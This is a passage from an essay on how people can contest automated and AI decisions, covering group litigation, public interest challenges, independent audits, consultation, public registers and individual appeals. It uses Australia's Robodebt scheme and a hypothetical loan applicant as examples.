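Group litigation lets people share the cost of a case, and a defendant can't easily end it by conceding one person's claim. But Cohen and Suzor point out that a group still needs a recognised legal claim and proof of who caused the harm. Courts may also insist on assessing each person's losses separately, and if the likely damages are small, lawyers have little reason to take the case. A group that thinks a lawful rule is unfair may have no legal claim.

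Perry Keller and Archie Drake, in *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), therefore want public interest organisations to contest the rules themselves. An organisation might ask a court to strike down a regulation, or press a regulator to define a harm more broadly. Keller and Drake would make this easier by giving people more grounds to sue over harm from AI and by adding some rights to explanation to freedom of information law, which normally covers only existing documents. They admit that few organisations can afford this work and that nobody elected these organisations to speak for the public. Organisations also have to choose cases they are likely to win, so they may pass over people whose cases are complicated.

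Audits can find faults that no individual could detect, such as a model that approves one religious group slightly more often than another. But someone outside the agency has to see the results. The Australian department had its 95% figure before Robodebt began, and an independent auditor who published it might have stopped the scheme. Cohen and Suzor want auditors to publish their reports, sell no other services to the companies they audit, and have protection from arbitrary dismissal. Tribunal members need that protection too. Cabinet declined to renew Carney's appointment in September 2017, the month of his fifth ruling. The timing doesn't prove that the rulings were the reason, but a member who hopes for another term might well hesitate to embarrass the government.

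Consultation before a system goes into use is cheaper than a lawsuit afterwards. Welfare advocates could have told the Australian government that many people on benefits have irregular earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* adds that students' incomes are especially hard to average, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting the main advocacy bodies before changing the social security system. An agency can still ignore the people it consults. Cohen and Suzor observe that AI companies tend to ask the public about narrow details after settling the main questions.

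A public register would at least tell people which systems exist. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme came close to proposing one. It recommended that departments say on their websites when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Cohen and Suzor would add a public database where people can report harm themselves, because companies may under-report their own failures. If our loan applicant could read there that three other women had found strangers' debts on their files, she would have good reason to suspect the software and would know whom to join.

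### The person whose mistake is her own

Collective routes may not help a person with an unusual problem. Suppose an auditor finds that the loan scheme decides 9,900 of 10,000 applications correctly. The auditor may reasonably recommend keeping the software, but 100 people will still have the wrong decision. If a clerk mistyped one applicant's income, the system may have no fault and she may have no group to join. A public justification of the scheme won't help her either, since she may fully agree with it.

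Group remedies also tend to come late. Most Robodebt victims got their money back without appealing, a great advantage over individual challenges, but some had waited years. A number of people with alleged debts under the scheme had died by suicide.

Neither Pamuk nor Lazar proposes to abolish individual challenges. Pamuk says that political accountability supplements court cases about people's rights, and Lazar thinks Vredenburgh's individual right to an explanation complements his argument. For Pettit, too, representatives can't entirely replace personal contestation.

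Individual appeals can also reveal faults in a system if somebody collects the results. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing tribunal rulings that reach significant legal conclusions, including first-stage rulings, and bringing them to senior officials' attention. In its *Government Response*, the Australian Government accepted all the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. In *Learning from merits review*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman urges all agencies whose decisions go to the tribunal to learn from its rulings.

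These measures would make it harder for officials to say they hadn't heard of a ruling, but they don't oblige an agency to reopen similar cases. A duty to reopen them would require staff in the loan scheme to search for other applicants whose records the software had matched by name alone, check each one, and reconsider any refusal that was based on a stranger's debt.
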